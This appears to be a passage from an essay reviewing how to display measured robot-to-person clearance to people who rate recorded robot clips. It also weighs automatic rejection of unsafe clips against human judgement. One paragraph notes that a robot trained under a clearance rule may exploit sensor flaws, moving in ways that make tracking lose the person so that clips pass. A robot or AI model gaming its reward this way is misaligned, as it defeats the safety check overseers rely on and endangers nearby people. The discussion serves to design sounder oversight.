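Metres are better than a danger score for showing raters how close a robot came to a person. *Digital-Twin Evaluation for Proactive Human-Robot Collision Avoidance via Prediction-Guided A-RRT* (2025) calculates a danger score by adding up contributions from many points on the robot, where a point at distance d within a limit D contributes cos(πd / 2D). With a limit of 0.5 m, one point 0.10 m from the person contributes 0.95, but two points 0.30 m away contribute 1.18 together. Such a score may suit a program that plans the robot's path, but a rater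 could think the robot came closer in the second case.

Pandey and colleagues describe two further problems with existing scores. One score multiplies distance by speed in a way that makes a robot standing still right next to someone appear to pose no risk. Others average the distance to everyone in the room, which can hide a close approach. If a robot is 0.10 m from one person and 3 m from two others, the average is about 2 m, so a display should show the smallest clearance instead.

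An overlay draws the measurement on the picture. Gassó Loncan and colleagues recorded a person near a robot arm and replayed the log with a coloured ball on each of the person's upper joints. Each ball was green when the joint was far from the gripper, yellow at about 0.5 m and red close by. Another ball on the gripper grew with the free space around it, and a graph showed the distances to the person's nose and wrists. They tried this with one person and didn't test whether it improved anyone's judgement.

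Their replay shows how a display can mislead when the sensor fails. If the software couldn't track a joint reliably, it recorded that joint's distance as zero, which looks like contact on the graph. The size of the gripper's ball excluded the zero and depended on the nearest remaining joint, so the ball grew. With their settings, if a hand 0.3 m from the gripper vanished and left a shoulder 0.9 m away as the nearest joint, the ball's diameter would jump from about 4 cm to 45 cm. The lost joint turned grey, which is a better signal because it doesn't suggest any distance. The system also measured only from the gripper to the joints, without accounting for the volume of either body. Gassó Loncan and colleagues note that the robot's elbow could hit someone too.

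Colour shows distance only coarsely. On the colour scale, which runs from 0 for red to 1 for green, a distance of 0.10 m scores 0.12 and 0.40 m scores 0.38. Raters have to tell red from orange to distinguish these distances, so a printed number would help.

An overlay is also still part of a flat picture. *Online and Offline Robot Programming via Augmented Reality Workspaces* (2021) describes depth as a general weakness of augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a view of the real scene. In that study, participants who moved around to see the scene from other angles worked faster and more accurately. A rater can't change the viewpoint of a video clip, but a replay built from measured positions could let them do so.

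The most common replay is a view from above. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) had 80 people watch top-down videos of a robot leading a person, after an example video to familiarise them with the view. They rated how competent they thought the robot seemed to the person following it. People can evidently rate a robot from such replays, though nobody checked how well they judged distance. A replay for judging distance should show the outlines of both bodies to scale, unlike the map in TouchSafeBench, which marks only their centres. It also needs a separate reading for height when an arm is involved.

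### Do such displays improve judgement?

A search found no experiment on whether measured distances help people rate recorded clips. The closest evidence comes from people operating robots.

In *Towards Safer Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2023), ten people operated a surgical robot with and without augmented-reality assistance. With the assistance, their average collisions fell from 23.8 to 13.7 and the average minimum distance rose from 0.05 cm to 0.19 cm. They took no longer and moved the instruments no further. In *In-Device Feedback in Immersive Head-Mounted Displays for Distance Perception During Teleoperation* (2022), people drove a ground vehicle remotely while lights or vibrations in their headset signalled the distance to obstacles. Either signal reduced collisions in four types of task, but using both worked no better than using one.

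These operators could correct their course as soon as a signal appeared, and the tasks contained real obstacles that they wanted to avoid. A rater only has to read "0.10 m" beside a clip. Raters who know the limit would probably apply it more accurately with a number than without one. It is less certain that they would apply it at all if nobody told them to.

Displays that add no measurement have done worse. The grid in Weidensager and colleagues' telepresence study didn't significantly improve distance estimates, yet most participants thought it had helped. In *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), showing people where a robot intended to go lowered their rating of the collision risk from 2.8 to 2.3 on a seven-point scale. The lower rating is welcome if the robot was safe, but it doesn't show that people had become better at telling safe robots from dangerous ones, so a reassuring overlay could raise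 the false-approval rate.

An experiment could show some raters a deliberately wrong number on a few clips to test whether the measurements make raters more accurate or just reassure them. If those raters approved a visible near-collision because the display showed 0.80 m, they would be trusting the number more than the video.

### Informing raters or overruling them

With automatic rejection, the developer sets a minimum clearance and software measures the clearance in each clip. The software rejects any clip below the minimum, even if a rater approves it.

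The argument for a fixed limit is that raters who know the distance may still approve a near-collision. Raters who see "0.10 m" might decide that the robot was quick and nobody minded, since many of Jafari and colleagues' volunteers were comfortable with close passes. Raters would also disagree about how close is too close. A fixed limit treats every clip alike, and a robot that breaks it can't make up for that with speed or a tidy finish.

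Luo and colleagues do something similar in SafeStage. One program checks whether the robot finished its task, another checks whether it broke the safety condition, and a run counts as a safe success only if it passes both checks. Their software counts a contact only if it lasts for several frames and its force exceeds 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a 10 g object. This filters out noise, but a similar rule for people could miss a brief brush against a sleeve.

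Automatic rejection and raters can also each catch near-collisions that the other misses. If raters approve 30% of near-collisions and the software misses 5%, both miss only 1.5%, provided their errors are unrelated. But the errors may well be related. If the 5% that the software misses are all clips in which a table hides the person's arm, and raters approve 90% of those, both miss 4.5%.

The argument against automatic rejection is that a fixed limit ignores what the robot was supposed to do. A robot that hands someone a cup has to come close, so the developer needs to set a separate limit for handovers before anyone sees the clips. A robot trained under the rule may also exploit flaws in the measurement, just as it may exploit a camera's blind spots. If a clip passes whenever the sensor loses track of the person, training will favour movements that cause this.

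A reasonable compromise is for software to reject a clip automatically only when the measured distance is clearly below the limit. With a limit of 0.30 m and a margin of 0.06 m, it would reject clips measured below 0.24 m and send those above 0.36 m to ordinary raters. Clips in between, and those with missing data, would go to someone with time to examine every camera and the log. With a margin of 1 m, the software could never reject a clip, because 0.30 m minus 1 m is less than zero, but it could still send clips above 1.30 m to ordinary raters.

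Raters should probably give their own answer before they see the measurement. Raters who know that software has already checked the distance may stop looking for danger. Their first answers would also let the developer measure the false-approval rate continuously, at no extra cost.

Correcting the rater's answer isn't enough if the reward model's only input is the misleading video. Even if software marks the close route as the loser in every comparison, the model can't reliably identify which future passes deserve a low reward, because the video doesn't show how wide the gap is. The developer should give the model the measured clearance as an input, or apply a separate penalty directly to the robot.

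### Does measurement make raters unnecessary?

If the developer can measure clearance to within a few centimetres, they have little reason to ask a rater whether the robot came within 0.30 m of someone, so the objection is right on that one question.

But clearance is only part of what makes a pass acceptable. A clearance of 0.30 m may be fine when the robot is carrying a folded towel but alarming when it is carrying a pan of hot oil. A robot can also keep its distance and still trap someone in a corner, startle them or leave a drawer open at shin height. Software could check for each of these if somebody had thought to write the rule, but people often can't write down everything they want from a robot, which is the reason given in the first section for using raters.

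Raters can also check the measurement. If the graph shows a steady 2 m while the video shows a gripper on someone's shoulder, the graph is wrong. A rater can notice that at once, even if they couldn't tell 0.10 m from 0.40 m.
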